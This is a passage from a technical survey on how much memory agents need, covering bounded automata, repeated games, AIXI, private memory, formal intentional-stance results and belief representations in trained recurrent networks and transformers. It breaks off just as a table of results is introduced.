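The problem becomes undecidable when the agent's memory and the length of the run are both unlimited. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can determine, for every POMDP, whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. They adapted an older result that no program can decide, for every probabilistic automaton, whether it accepts some input string with a probability above a given threshold. A probabilistic automaton is a finite-state machine that changes state at random in response to its input.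 A POMDP whose percepts carry no information is such an automaton, with the agent's actions as its input.

If some plan exceeds the threshold, then some finite plan does, and a finite-state controller can carry it out. But the theorem implies that no computable formula can take a description of the POMDP and give a number of states that is always enough. With such a formula, a program could test every controller of that size and decide whether any plan exceeds the threshold, which the theorem shows is impossible.

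Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, compared agents with and without memory over a limited number of steps. In their model, the environment's response may depend on the whole history, and the agent must be certain to complete its task. Deciding whether such an agent exists is PSPACE-complete if the agent may remember everything, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it reacts only to the present state. Σ₂ᵖ is a class between NP and PSPACE that researchers believe to be easier than PSPACE.

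Their proof for memoryless agents uses a game about a logical formula. The agent sets x₁, the environment sets y₁, the agent sets x₂, and so on, and the agent wins if the formula comes out true. When the agent sets x₂, the state is the same whatever y₁ was. A memoryless agent must therefore fix all its choices in advance, and it can guarantee a win only if they work against every choice by the environment. An agent with memory can respond to each y. If the formula requires x₂ to equal y₁, for example, only an agent with memory can guarantee a win. Sometimes no memoryless policy works, but the problem is easier for memoryless agents because there are fewer policies to consider.

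Laurence and colleagues found the same Σ₂ᵖ difficulty for agents that remember a fixed number of recent steps, and for "oblivious" agents that know only how many steps have passed. In deterministic environments, the problem is NP-complete for both of these types and for agents with full recall. An agent's policy determines its whole run there, so an agent with only a clock can match any agent with full recall by following a list of actions.

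### Telling two coins apart

Knowing that an agent has m states does not yet say how much evidence it can use. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover answered this in 1970 for one basic task. A coin lands heads either 60 per cent or 40 per cent of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. The agent sees an unlimited series of tosses and keeps guessing which coin it is. It has m states and may change between them at random. Its long-run probability of error cannot be lower than

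1 / (1 + 1.5ᵐ⁻¹)

| States | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40 per cent |
| 5 | 16.5 per cent |
| 10 | 2.5 per cent |

Even with an unlimited series of tosses, an agent with two states can do no better than one that guesses from the latest toss alone, which is wrong 40 per cent of the time. An agent that could count without limit would eventually make almost no errors.

The formula comes from arranging the m states in a row and having the agent move right only after heads and left only after tails, each with some probability. In the long run, it crosses between two neighbouring states equally often in each direction. The odds of finding it in the right-hand state rather than the left-hand one are therefore proportional to 0.6/0.4 for one coin and 0.4/0.6 for the other, so they differ by a factor of 2.25. For the two states at the ends of the row, the odds differ by a factor of 2.25ᵐ⁻¹.

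The agent errs least if it spends nearly all its time at the ends, where the evidence is strongest. It can do this by leaving an end state only rarely, even after a contrary toss. If its error is e for both coins, the odds of finding it at the right end rather than the left are (1 − e)/e for one coin and e/(1 − e) for the other. Therefore

((1 − e)/e)² = 2.25ᵐ⁻¹

which gives the formula. Hellman and Cover proved that no other arrangement does better. The improvement over simple counting is large. A five-state counter that moves after every toss, and stops only when it reaches an end, is wrong about 27 per cent of the time.

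Andrea Wilson studied a similar agent that has to make one decision at an unpredictable time and may receive many kinds of signal. According to the summary in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018), if the decision is likely to be far off, the best N-state automaton ignores all signals except the strongest one for each possibility, and it rarely leaves its end states. The coin calculation suggests why it ignores weak signals. Each step along the row takes up one of a limited number of states, so the agent should move only on the strongest evidence.

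An automaton of this kind can appear biased. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, two five-state automata start in neighbouring states and receive the same signals. The early signals are misleading and push one automaton into an end state, while the other stops just short of it. When the signals start to favour the truth, the first automaton stays there and the second moves all the way to the other end. They reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, although both make the best possible use of five states. The order of the signals would not affect an agent with unlimited memory.

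End states that the agent rarely leaves are a poor design if the environment can change. Halpern and colleagues considered an environment that switches between good and bad with probability 0.001 per step. A risky action earns 1 when the environment is good, loses 1 when it is bad, and produces one of four signals. A safe action earns nothing and produces no signal. Their automaton moves up a state after the most favourable signal, moves down after the least favourable one, and ignores the other two. It takes the risky action in every state except the lowest, where it usually takes the safe action but occasionally tries the risky one. It averages more than 0.4 per step with five states and more than 0.15 with two. An agent that always knew whether the environment was good or bad would average 0.5, so most of the benefit of memory comes from the first few states.

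Sometimes even a second state is unnecessary. In *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, Halpern and Seeman (2016) simulated an animal that has to find enough food to survive a winter of 500 steps. With parameters from an earlier biological model, an animal that always chose the safe food source when it could survived about 91 per cent of the time, almost as often as one that knew the state of the environment. A two-state automaton that responded to its latest results from the risky source survived about 85 per cent of the time. When the safe source was less reliable and the animal could choose more often, the two-state automaton survived about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for an animal that always chose the safe source. The automaton's lower survival rate in the first setting was due to its particular rule, since the best two-state rule can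 ignore its second state and so can never do worse than the best one-state rule.

### Automata in repeated games

A limit on states can help agents that play against each other. Suppose two players play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both betray, and 4 and 0 if only one betrays. Each uses a two-state automaton that cooperates until the other player betrays and betrays from then on. A player could gain only by first betraying in round 100, when the other can no longer respond. But an automaton whose input is always cooperation needs 100 states to wait until that round. With fewer, its state in round 100 is one it has already been in, so it would also have betrayed earlier and lost more than it gained.

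If both players are limited to automata with between 2 and 99 states, cooperation in every round is therefore an equilibrium. Abraham Neyman's 1985 theorem establishes that essentially cooperative equilibria also exist for much larger automata. For any fixed whole number k and a large enough number of rounds n, the automata can have between n^(1/k) and nᵏ states. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis raised the upper limit to sizes less than exponential in n, the condition that Russell and Subramanian cite.

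In 1986, Ariel Rubinstein let players use as many states as they liked, but penalized them slightly for each one. A player then drops any state it never uses. In an unlimited game, this undermines the two-state automaton above, because two copies of it cooperate forever and never enter the punishment state. Either player could get the same payoff with one state fewer by switching to an automaton that always cooperates. The other player could then betray it in every round without being punished.

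Cooperation can survive if the players use the punishment state at the start. One such automaton begins by betraying and moves to cooperation only after the other player has also betrayed. If the other player betrays later, it returns to its first state. Two copies betray each other once and then cooperate, so each averages 3 in the long run. Against this automaton, a one-state player averages 2.5 if it always betrays and 0 if it always cooperates. Both players therefore have a reason to keep their second state, as long as keeping it reduces their payoff by less than the half point per round they would lose without it.

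## Agents as functions of their history, and machines read as believers (1999 to 2025)

Much of the theory of general agents gives the agent its whole history as input at every step, whereas limits on states and penalties for states treat memory as something inside the machine. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of an optimal agent that starts without knowing its environment.

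AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. It drops every program that would have produced a different history, and uses the remaining weights to find the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon. This is backward induction with a weighted mixture of programs in place of the known probabilities Pr(o | h, a). No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can determine in general what every other program will output.

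The weights amount to a belief about which program is the environment, and a device that approximated AIXI might well store them. But as a mathematical function, AIXI has no state, because it recomputes the weights from the history each time.

### State-based agents and functions of the past

In his 1999 chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Michael Wooldridge asked whether internal state lets an agent do anything that a function of its history cannot. His "standard" agent maps the whole sequence of percepts to an action. His state-based agent starts in some internal state, updates it with each percept and chooses its action from the updated state. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent if, in every environment, the same set of histories can occur with either. Wooldridge concluded that the two kinds of agent are "identical in their expressive power".

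To turn a state-based agent into a standard one, a designer defines a function that begins with the starting state, applies the update rule to each percept so far in turn, and returns the action for the final state. To do the reverse, the designer can use the percept sequences as the internal states, with an update rule that appends the latest percept. This needs infinitely many states if the run is unlimited, so the equivalence fails for finite-state machines, as the perfect-square task shows.

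Neither design can make up for a missing sensor. Wooldridge imagines a world with two facts, whether a room is warm enough and whether John Major is Prime Minister, and a thermostat that senses only the temperature. If the two facts are unrelated, the thermostat could not respond to who is Prime Minister even if it recorded every reading it took.

### Private notes

Wooldridge's agents are deterministic, so anyone who knows the design can recompute their internal states from their percepts. An agent that makes random notes is harder to replace with a function of its history. Alexander (2023), in *Private memory confers no advantage*, imagines an agent with scratch paper outside the environment. At each step the agent sees the history and all its earlier notes, then chooses an action and a new note, either of which may be random. The environment responds only to the history.

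For example, suppose an agent has to turn left or right at every step and has two biased coins, one that gives "left" 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time. Before its first turn, the agent picks a coin at random, notes which one it picked, and uses that coin from then on. Without the note, an agent cannot be certain from its history which coin to use.

Alexander proved that some agent without private memory nevertheless gives every history exactly the same probability in every environment. Let P(h) be the probability that the original agent would take the actions in h if it received the percepts in h. The replacement plays action a after history h with probability

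π′(a | h) = P(ha) / P(h)

where ha is the history h followed by a. If P(h) is zero, the original agent could never have reached h, and the replacement can take any fixed action. In the example, the chance of one left turn is 0.5 and the chance of two in a row is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41. After one left turn, the replacement therefore turns left again with probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82.

| Turns so far | Probability that the next turn is left |
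|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| left | 0.82 |
| left, left | 0.89 |
| left, right | 0.50 |

The replacement behaves like an observer who works out from the past turns which coin the original agent is probably using.

The formula gives proper probabilities because the original agent must do something after h, so the values of P(ha) add up to P(h). The rest of the proof is by induction on the length of the history. The empty history has probability one under both agents. If h has the same probability under both, so does h followed by one more percept, because the environment gives that percept the same probability in either case. For one more action, Alexander uses the fact that the probability of a history is P(h) times a factor that depends only on the environment. The replacement multiplies this by P(ha)/P(h), which cancels P(h) and leaves P(ha) times the same factor, as for the original agent.

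Equal probabilities for every history imply equal expected rewards. If the expected total is undefined for one agent, as it is when rewards alternate forever between 1 and −1, it is undefined for the other too. The theorem also gives a short proof of an earlier result by Alexander, David Quarel, Len Du and Hutter. They had shown that, for any weighted collection of agents, a single agent without private memory earns the weighted average of their scores in every environment. An agent with private memory can earn this average by picking a member of the collection at random according to the weights, remembering the choice and imitating that member throughout. By the theorem, some agent without private memory produces every history with the same probability, so it earns the same average.

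### What the replacement costs

Alexander stresses that the replacement may need far more computation than the original agent. To find P(h), it generally has to consider every sequence of notes the original agent might have written. If the agent writes one of two possible notes at each step, there are more than a billion such sequences after 30 steps. With infinitely many possible notes, the replacement has to sum infinite series. It needs much less computation if the agent consults only its latest note and percept, because it can then update one probability for each possible note, much as a belief state tracks hidden states of the environment.

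The replacement may also need more memory. The agent with two coins stores one bit, but its replacement has to track how many more left turns than right turns there have been, and this difference can grow without limit. No finite-state machine whose state depends only on the history can therefore reproduce the behaviour exactly, although a two-state machine with a private note can. The theorem covers what an agent can achieve with the whole history available, so it does not show that a physical device could do without its notes.

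The proof also excludes environments that can simulate the agent. Such an environment could run a copy of the agent, read the copy's scratch paper and reward only agents that write on it, so two agents with the same outward behaviour could earn different scores. Alexander points out that human memory is not strictly private either, because the brain is part of the physical world and others can observe or alter it. Whether a task requires private memory therefore depends on what the environment has access to and what the history contains.

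### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists had a closely related result 70 years earlier. Harold Kuhn distinguished two ways for a player to randomise. In a mixed strategy, the player picks a complete plan at random before the game and follows it throughout, whereas in a behaviour strategy the player makes a fresh random choice at each decision. In 1953 Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall, who never forgets an observation or a move, can replace any mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy that leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged, whatever the other players do.

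A player who follows a randomly chosen plan must remember which plan it was, so the plan acts as a private note. Like Alexander's replacement, the behaviour strategy takes the probability of the player's moves so far followed by the next one, and divides it by the probability of the moves so far. Kuhn's player chooses the note before play begins, while Alexander's agents can write new random notes at every step and may run forever.

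The condition of perfect recall matters. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice, and an opponent who sees neither choice guesses a direction. The player wins if the two choices match and the opponent guessed the other direction. A player who remembers the first choice can toss a coin, repeat the result, and win half the time whatever the opponent guesses. A player who forgets the first choice and randomizes each choice independently can guarantee winning at most a quarter of the time. One private bit, set by a coin toss before the game, would restore this to half. Private memory helps this player because the history available to the player omits the player's own past actions, which the history in Alexander's theorem always includes.

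### Beliefs in a Moore machine

An agent defined as a function of its history has no inner workings to examine, but if a machine has states, one can ask whether they amount to beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an observer may adopt a "stance" that treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, replaced the test of predictive success with one of consistency.

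Their systems are stochastic Moore machines, whose output depends only on the present state and whose next state may be random. To interpret such a machine, an observer chooses a POMDP and a map ψ that assigns to every machine state m a probability distribution ψ(m) over the hidden states of that POMDP. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- When an input moves the machine from m to m′, ψ(m′) is the result of updating ψ(m) by Bayes' rule on the machine's action and that input.
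- The output in state m is an optimal action for the belief ψ(m).

The first condition does not restrict how the machine responds to inputs that are impossible under the chosen POMDP. The rewards and hidden states are part of the interpretation, so the machine need not receive any reward, and nothing in its surroundings has to correspond to the hidden states.

As an existence proof, Biehl and Virgo built a machine from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. Its state is a number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states, and its output changes at 0.1188. The machine updates this number using only an arithmetical formula. From state 0, for instance, the first of its two inputs takes it to 0.25, the value Bayes' rule gives for Sondik's problem.

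The machine does not have to store probabilities. The five-state controller for the tiger problem stores only a count, but each state corresponds to one of the five beliefs that can arise. If ψ maps each state to its belief, every transition agrees with Bayes' rule and every output is optimal, so the controller has a consistent interpretation as a solution to the problem.

A machine can act optimally in a particular POMDP and still fail the test for that POMDP. In the earlier problem of the hidden switch, which flips with probability 0.3 between steps, the best answer is always the latest sensor reading. A two-state Moore machine can store that reading and report it. But the correct belief after a reading of "up" also depends on earlier readings, and the machine has one state for all histories that end in "up", so no map from its two states to beliefs can follow Bayes' rule for this switch.

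The same machine does have a consistent interpretation if the switch is assumed to flip with probability 0.5. Earlier readings are then uninformative, and the belief after "up" is always 0.85, the accuracy of the sensor. An observer can therefore treat the machine as an agent that wrongly believes the switch is completely unpredictable between steps but still acts optimally. Biehl and Virgo accept such cases because they require beliefs to be consistent, not necessarily correct. Knowledge in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's sense, by contrast, is always true.

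The definition requires exact Bayesian updating, so it excludes any machine whose updating is only approximate, including most practical systems that track uncertain quantities.

### Goals read from behaviour alone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, drop the machine's internal states from the description. They represent a system by what they call a transducer, which gives the probabilities of the system's next action and, for each possible pair of action and percept, another transducer describing its behaviour from then on. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs.

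The observer pairs the system with a "teleo-environment", an environment that also produces a success signal the system cannot see. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. The teleo-environment combines a goal with beliefs about the world, and it doesn't have to resemble the system's real surroundings. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to any system whose behaviour is optimal for it.

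Such attributions remain valid as the system acts. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any action and percept the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The proof is by contradiction. If some other continuation did better after a certain history, the agent could switch to it after that history and follow the original policy everywhere else. Its overall chance of success would then be higher, so the original policy would not have been optimal.

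Richard Bellman's principle of optimality in dynamic programming has the same form, but the update here conditions not only on the action and the percept but also, unusually, on success not having happened yet, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters world X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters world Y, where only action B can bring a first one. The worlds look the same to the agent, so ordinary Bayesian updating gives world X probability 0.9 and seems to favour A.

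But a second success is worth nothing. If B is certain to work in world Y, an agent that chooses B is certain to succeed at least once, whereas one that chooses A succeeds with probability 0.9. So the agent should act as if it were in world Y. An observer who prefers ordinary updating can instead attribute to the agent a modified environment in which success never occurs twice. Each policy has the same chance of success there as in the original environment, and an optimal policy stays optimal after ordinary updates.

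The principle can fail when memory is limited. McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver, who passes an endless series of identical exits and wants to leave at the second. A driver without memory who continues past each exit with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the best policy is to leave at the next one, but a driver without memory keeps tossing the coin. The policy that was the best available at the start is therefore no longer the best available for what remains. The proof by contradiction does not apply, because a driver who switched policies after the first exit would need to remember having passed it.

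### Every deterministic policy has a goal

McGregor and colleagues also worked out which policies are uniquely optimal for some goal. Among policies without memory limits, these are exactly the deterministic ones.

A policy that ever makes a random choice is a mixture of two other policies, which differ in the probabilities they give the options in that choice. Its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well or better, and the random policy can be optimal but is never the only optimal policy.

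For the converse, we can build a test environment for each deterministic policy. At every step, the environment produces a random percept and has a 3/4 chance of signalling success, as long as the agent has followed the policy exactly. After one deviation, success becomes impossible. An agent that follows the policy fails for n steps in a row with probability (1/4)ⁿ, so it is certain to succeed over an unlimited run. Any other policy has some chance of deviating before its first success, so it may never succeed. The absent-minded driver does not contradict this result, because the coin-tossing policy is uniquely optimal only among policies without memory.

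The memory an optimal agent needs can therefore range from none to an unlimited amount. Vardhan's perfect-square rule is deterministic, so it is the only optimal policy in some environment, and no finite-state machine is optimal there. In another environment, the only optimal policy is to always give the same action, which needs no memory. In each case the environment has to compute the prescribed action to check whether the agent took it, so if the policy depends on an unlimited count, the environment must keep that count too.

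McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as a kind of "no-go" result for anyone hoping to recognise agents by their behaviour. Every deterministic system behaves like a perfectly rational agent whose goal requires exactly what the system does. Random systems also have some interpretation, since any policy is optimal if nothing it does affects the chance of success. They concede that such interpretations are rarely useful, and that their theory gives no grounds for preferring a natural attribution to a contrived one. They suspect that the theory would need to account for limited resources to do so.

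### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a version of this question that is directly about mechanisms. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, from a 2024 research project, takes up his question together with related work by John Wentworth. Its working idea of an agent's architecture has three parts: a model of the world that improves with observation, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of actions, and a representation of the agent's values used to select among those results.

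The obvious objection is a lookup table, which can reproduce an agent's behaviour without a model, a planner or values. Garrabrant did not regard this as a direct counterexample, because the only way to find a table that acts well might be to run an agent-like search for it. The architecture could then lie in the table's history.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* tries to exclude tables in two other ways. One is to limit the length of the program, since the number of rows in a table grows exponentially with the agent's lifetime, but the limit must be loose enough to admit a real agent. The other is to test the program in more environments until it receives percept sequences for which the table has no row. The choice of environments also matters for programs that are not tables. If every test is a maze without loops, a program with none of the architecture in question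 can always reach the end by following the left wall.

The hoped-for theorem would derive a minimum amount of agent structure from a program's length, running time and performance. It is not yet a precise conjecture, because nobody has defined "amount of agent structure", and it might turn out to be false.

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, made the argument about length quantitative. Suppose a program has given the right output on many different inputs. A lookup table must contain an entry for each of those inputs and each of their outputs, whereas a program that computes the function has a fixed length however many inputs one tests. Even with the best possible encoding, a table with N entries in total, where the i-th distinct entry appears nᵢ times, has a length of at least

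Σ nᵢ log₂(N / nᵢ) bits, summed over the distinct entries

If all the entries differ, this is N log₂ N. A program of one million bits that answers about 31,400 inputs correctly, with a different output each time, is therefore too short to be a table. The bound leaves out the code that searches the table and decodes its entries, so a real table would be longer. Ginsberg had counted circuits to show that most plans have no short description. Harwood instead infers from a program's shortness that there is some regularity in what it computes.

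Suppose the corridor agent turns the right way for both signs in corridors of every length from 1 to 5,000 steps. A table listing these 10,000 histories with the correct turns would need more than 160,000 bits. The two-state machine fits in 24 bits because it has eight combinations of state and percept, each with one bit for the next state and two for the action. The machine is clearly not a table of histories, but it is still a lookup table, with eight rows indexed by state and percept. The table can be this small because the machine has one bit of memory.

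Readers of Harwood's argument raised a similar difficulty. A program could first reduce its input to a few cases and then look up the answer, as when it squares the last digit of a number using a ten-row table. Harwood replied that such a program has captured something real about the function, so it should not count as a mere table. Another reader suggested that a more robust bound would depend on the number of distinct outputs, but agents often have only a few actions, so such a bound would rule out very little. Even where Harwood's bound applies, it shows only that the program uses some pattern, which need not involve planning or a model of the world.

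### Causal states

In the physics of complex systems, the standard measure of the memory a behaviour requires is based on causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same probabilities of future actions for every possible sequence of future percepts. For a deterministic agent, the causal states are the equivalence classes of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Each causal state also corresponds to one of the transducers that McGregor and colleagues' system can develop into.

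Elliott, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories*, measure memory by its entropy. If the agent is in causal state s with probability P(s), it stores

−Σ P(s) log₂ P(s) bits, summed over s

on average. Two equally common states require one bit, and less if one is much rarer than the other. These probabilities depend on the percepts that the agent receives, so the same behaviour may require more memory in one environment than in another.

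No ordinary memory that depends only on the history can do better. It can merge histories within a causal state, but merging them across causal states would give some of the agent's later actions the wrong probabilities. The agent with two biased coins avoids this limit because its note contains a random choice that the history does not determine.

### Quantum memory

An agent with quantum memory can need less memory than the classical minimum. Classical memory states can always be told apart, but quantum states can overlap, so that no measurement reliably distinguishes them. The overlap ranges from 0 for perfectly distinguishable states to 1 for identical ones. If an agent would respond in similar ways after two histories, it can store them as overlapping states, which lowers the entropy of its memory. For two equally common states with an overlap of 0.8, the entropy falls from 1 bit to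 about 0.47.

The percepts and actions remain ordinary data. *Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents* (2026) describes a circuit that updates the memory according to the percept and passes the percept on unchanged. A measurement then produces the action.

Elliott and colleagues proved that the best quantum agent needs exactly one quantum state for each causal state. They also proved that the overlap between two of these quantum states cannot exceed the similarity of the behaviour that follows from them. If some sequence of percepts would reveal with certainty which of the two states the agent was in, the overlap must be zero. Otherwise, their method always produces overlapping states.

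Their main example is a clock that ticks at random intervals and starts again whenever it receives a reset signal. The agent has to keep track of the time since the last tick or reset in order to tick with the right probability. An ordinary memory needs roughly one more bit each time the designer halves the length of a step, so it grows without limit. A quantum agent can store similar elapsed times in states that overlap almost completely, because those times lead to nearly the same future behaviour. For a large class of such clocks, its memory stays below a fixed bound however short the steps become.

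Entropy is an appropriate measure when many agents run the same strategy and share a memory. A single agent is limited by the number of perfectly distinguishable states its memory can hold, which can be large even when the entropy is low. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) reports that the same change to a strategy can make it harder for an agent with ordinary memory and easier for one with quantum memory, so which of two strategies is harder can depend on the type of memory.

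These savings are available only for behaviour that is partly random. If a deterministic agent has two different causal states, some sequence of percepts must lead to different actions from each with certainty, so their quantum states cannot overlap. In the corridor, the agent's action at the junction reveals which sign it saw, so a quantum agent has to store the full bit. The quantum states also cannot overlap for any policy that is the only optimal one for some goal in McGregor and colleagues' sense, because such a policy has to be deterministic and, as they proved, the environment must be able to produce every percept at every step.

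## What trained recurrent networks keep in their hidden state (2015 to 2026)

In the circuits and controllers described so far, a designer wrote the update rule or derived it from a known environment. A recurrent neural network learns its update rule from experience, and nobody specifies what it should store. Researchers can therefore examine trained networks to find out what successful agents store.

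### Registers with learned contents

A recurrent network is a Mealy machine whose registers hold real numbers. At each step it computes

- new hidden state = g(input, old hidden state)
- output = f(input, old hidden state)

The hidden state is a list of numbers, often several hundred. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that define f and g. In the experiments below, the weights stay fixed once training ends, so only the hidden state carries information from one step to the next. Such a network is technically a finite-state machine when run on a digital computer, but a hidden state of just 64 numbers, each 32 bits long, allows 2²⁰⁴⁸ states.

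Two common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, protect stored values with gates. A GRU updates each register by the rule

new value = z × old value + (1 − z) × candidate

and computes both the candidate and the gate z, which lies between 0 and 1, from the input and the hidden state. The one-bit machine for the cue-and-corridor task has exactly this form, with the percept's first bit as z and its second bit as the candidate. A learned gate is rarely so clean. With z at 0.99 and a candidate of zero, 90 per cent of a stored value survives ten steps, but only 37 per cent survives a hundred.

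Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer, the design behind most large language models, stores the earlier inputs themselves as its context and computes each output from all of them. It resembles a combinational circuit that receives the history as input, up to some maximum length. Practical systems save intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but they could recompute those results from the context.

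Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone introduced deep recurrent Q-learning in 2015. Their method trains a recurrent network to estimate Q(h, a), the expected score of action a after history h, by moving each estimate towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(h′, a′)

where r is the reward the agent has just received and h′ is the longer history. The agent needs no model of the environment and never calculates a belief state.

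In 2016, two groups trained recurrent agents on families of tasks, a method now called RL² after one of their systems. Each episode presents a new task from the family, and the network receives its last action and reward as inputs. Because the weights do not change during an episode, the agent can adapt to the new task only through its hidden state. Pedro Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that an agent fully trained this way must behave like an optimal Bayesian agent, and that its hidden state should track the same information.

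### Two machines that simulate each other

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested that argument in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all with known optimal solutions. In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts. If each lever either pays out or doesn't, an optimal agent only has to store the number of successes and failures for each. The researchers trained ten LSTM networks per task, on episodes of 20 steps.

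The trained networks behaved almost optimally. In the basic bandit task, training reduced the gap between the network's reward and the optimal agent's from 0.109 to 0.005.

Mikulik and colleagues compared the machines internally using simulation, a standard relation between state machines. Machine M simulates machine N if some map from N's states to M's preserves both the transitions and the outputs. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other. Exact maps are impractical for real-valued states, so the researchers trained a small network to act as the map. On new episodes, they measured the distance between the mapped state and the true one, and the difference in outputs when a machine acted from the mapped state.

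The optimal agent simulated the trained networks well. When it acted from a state mapped from the network's hidden state in the basic bandit task, its reward differed from the network's by only 0.002. The reverse simulation, in which the network acted from a state mapped from the optimal agent's counts, was worse, with a gap of 0.104 in the same task and 0.430 in a bandit task with normally distributed payouts.

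Mikulik and colleagues suspected that the networks keep distinctions they do not need. For a coin with an unknown bias, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the optimal agent is in the same state after both. A network may be in a different state after each, in which case no function can map the optimal agent's states to the network's. After 20 tosses there are 21 possible counts of heads but more than a million possible sequences. Training rewards good predictions but does not make the network merge equivalent histories, so it need not produce the minimal machine of the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

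The method may explain part of the failure. The map set only as many directions of the hidden state as there are numbers in the optimal agent's state, and replaced the rest of the bandit networks' 512 dimensions with average values. Those few directions held at least 90 per cent of the variation, but the rest could still affect the output.

### Measuring the belief in bits

The hidden fact in that study's tasks, such as a lever's payout rate, was fixed, but a POMDP can also have a hidden state that changes as the agent acts. For *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained five kinds of recurrent network by deep recurrent Q-learning and measured the mutual information between hidden state and belief. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another, whatever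 form their relationship takes.

One task was a version of the cue-and-corridor task, a T-shaped maze with treasure either up or down at the far end. With a corridor of length 50, there are 102 combinations of position and treasure location, so the belief carries at most log₂ 102, or about 6.7 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network below 5 bits achieved the highest score.

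The networks stored far more than the one bit needed to act optimally, because their training made them estimate scores as well as choose actions. The treasure is worth 4 points and the discount factor is 0.98, so the expected score rises from about 1.5 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction. A network has to keep track of its position to predict this score. The memory a trained agent uses can therefore depend on its training method as well as its goal.

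Scores and mutual information rose together during training. Their linear correlation was 0.82 in the maze of length 50 and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other tasks. Those tasks included a longer maze, a maze where the agent sometimes moved at random, and a mountain walk where it sensed only a noisy reading of its altitude.

High mutual information alone would be weak evidence of a belief, since a complete record of the history would also determine the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues made that explanation less likely by adding hidden variables that drifted at random and did not affect the score, along with noisy readings of them. During training, the hidden state came to carry more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. This continued long after the policy had become optimal. The networks thus learned to drop much of what their task did not require,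 but the experiment did not test whether they used the information they kept.

### Belief geometry in transformers

A transformer does not have to compress its past, so it may have less reason than a recurrent network to compute a belief. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from known random processes. They then looked for the correct belief in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

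Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is a set of three probabilities, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that can arise form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final layer to the three probabilities. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, including for inputs left out of the fit. The pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

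A second process tested whether the network represented the belief or only the probabilities of the next symbol. A simpler example of theirs shows how two observers with different beliefs can make the same prediction about the next symbol. A sequence repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. An observer who starts with no information and sees "01" can conclude that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. An observer who instead sees "10" also considers 0 and 1 equally likely next, but expects a 1 after that with probability 3/4.

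In the second process, too, many of the 36 distinct beliefs give the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). The researchers found the beliefs only when they combined all the layers. The last layer can discard distinctions that do not affect the next symbol, because the transformer can recompute them from the context at the next position.

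Shai and colleagues note that they did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updating. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without a linear representation of the belief, so good prediction does not require this geometry, even though training tends to produce it. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) extends the approach to transformers trained on games of chance. It justifies looking for linear representations on the grounds that the probability of each next percept is a linear function of the belief. But all these networks predict sequences, and an agent also has to choose actions that affect what it learns.

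### The tiger problem with learned memory

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), Kuo, Dabney and colleagues repeated the two-way simulation test on agents in six kinds of POMDP, including the tiger problem. They compared an ordinary RL² agent, trained only on reward, with one whose memory was trained only to predict the next percept and reward. In both agents, 256 recurrent units feed a much smaller bottleneck layer, and the rest of the policy receives only that layer's output. The design resembles Rosenschein and Kaelbling's division of an agent into a perception half with registers and an action half without them.

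The table shows the average squared error in predicting a layer of each network from the correct belief. A low error means the layer contains little besides the belief.

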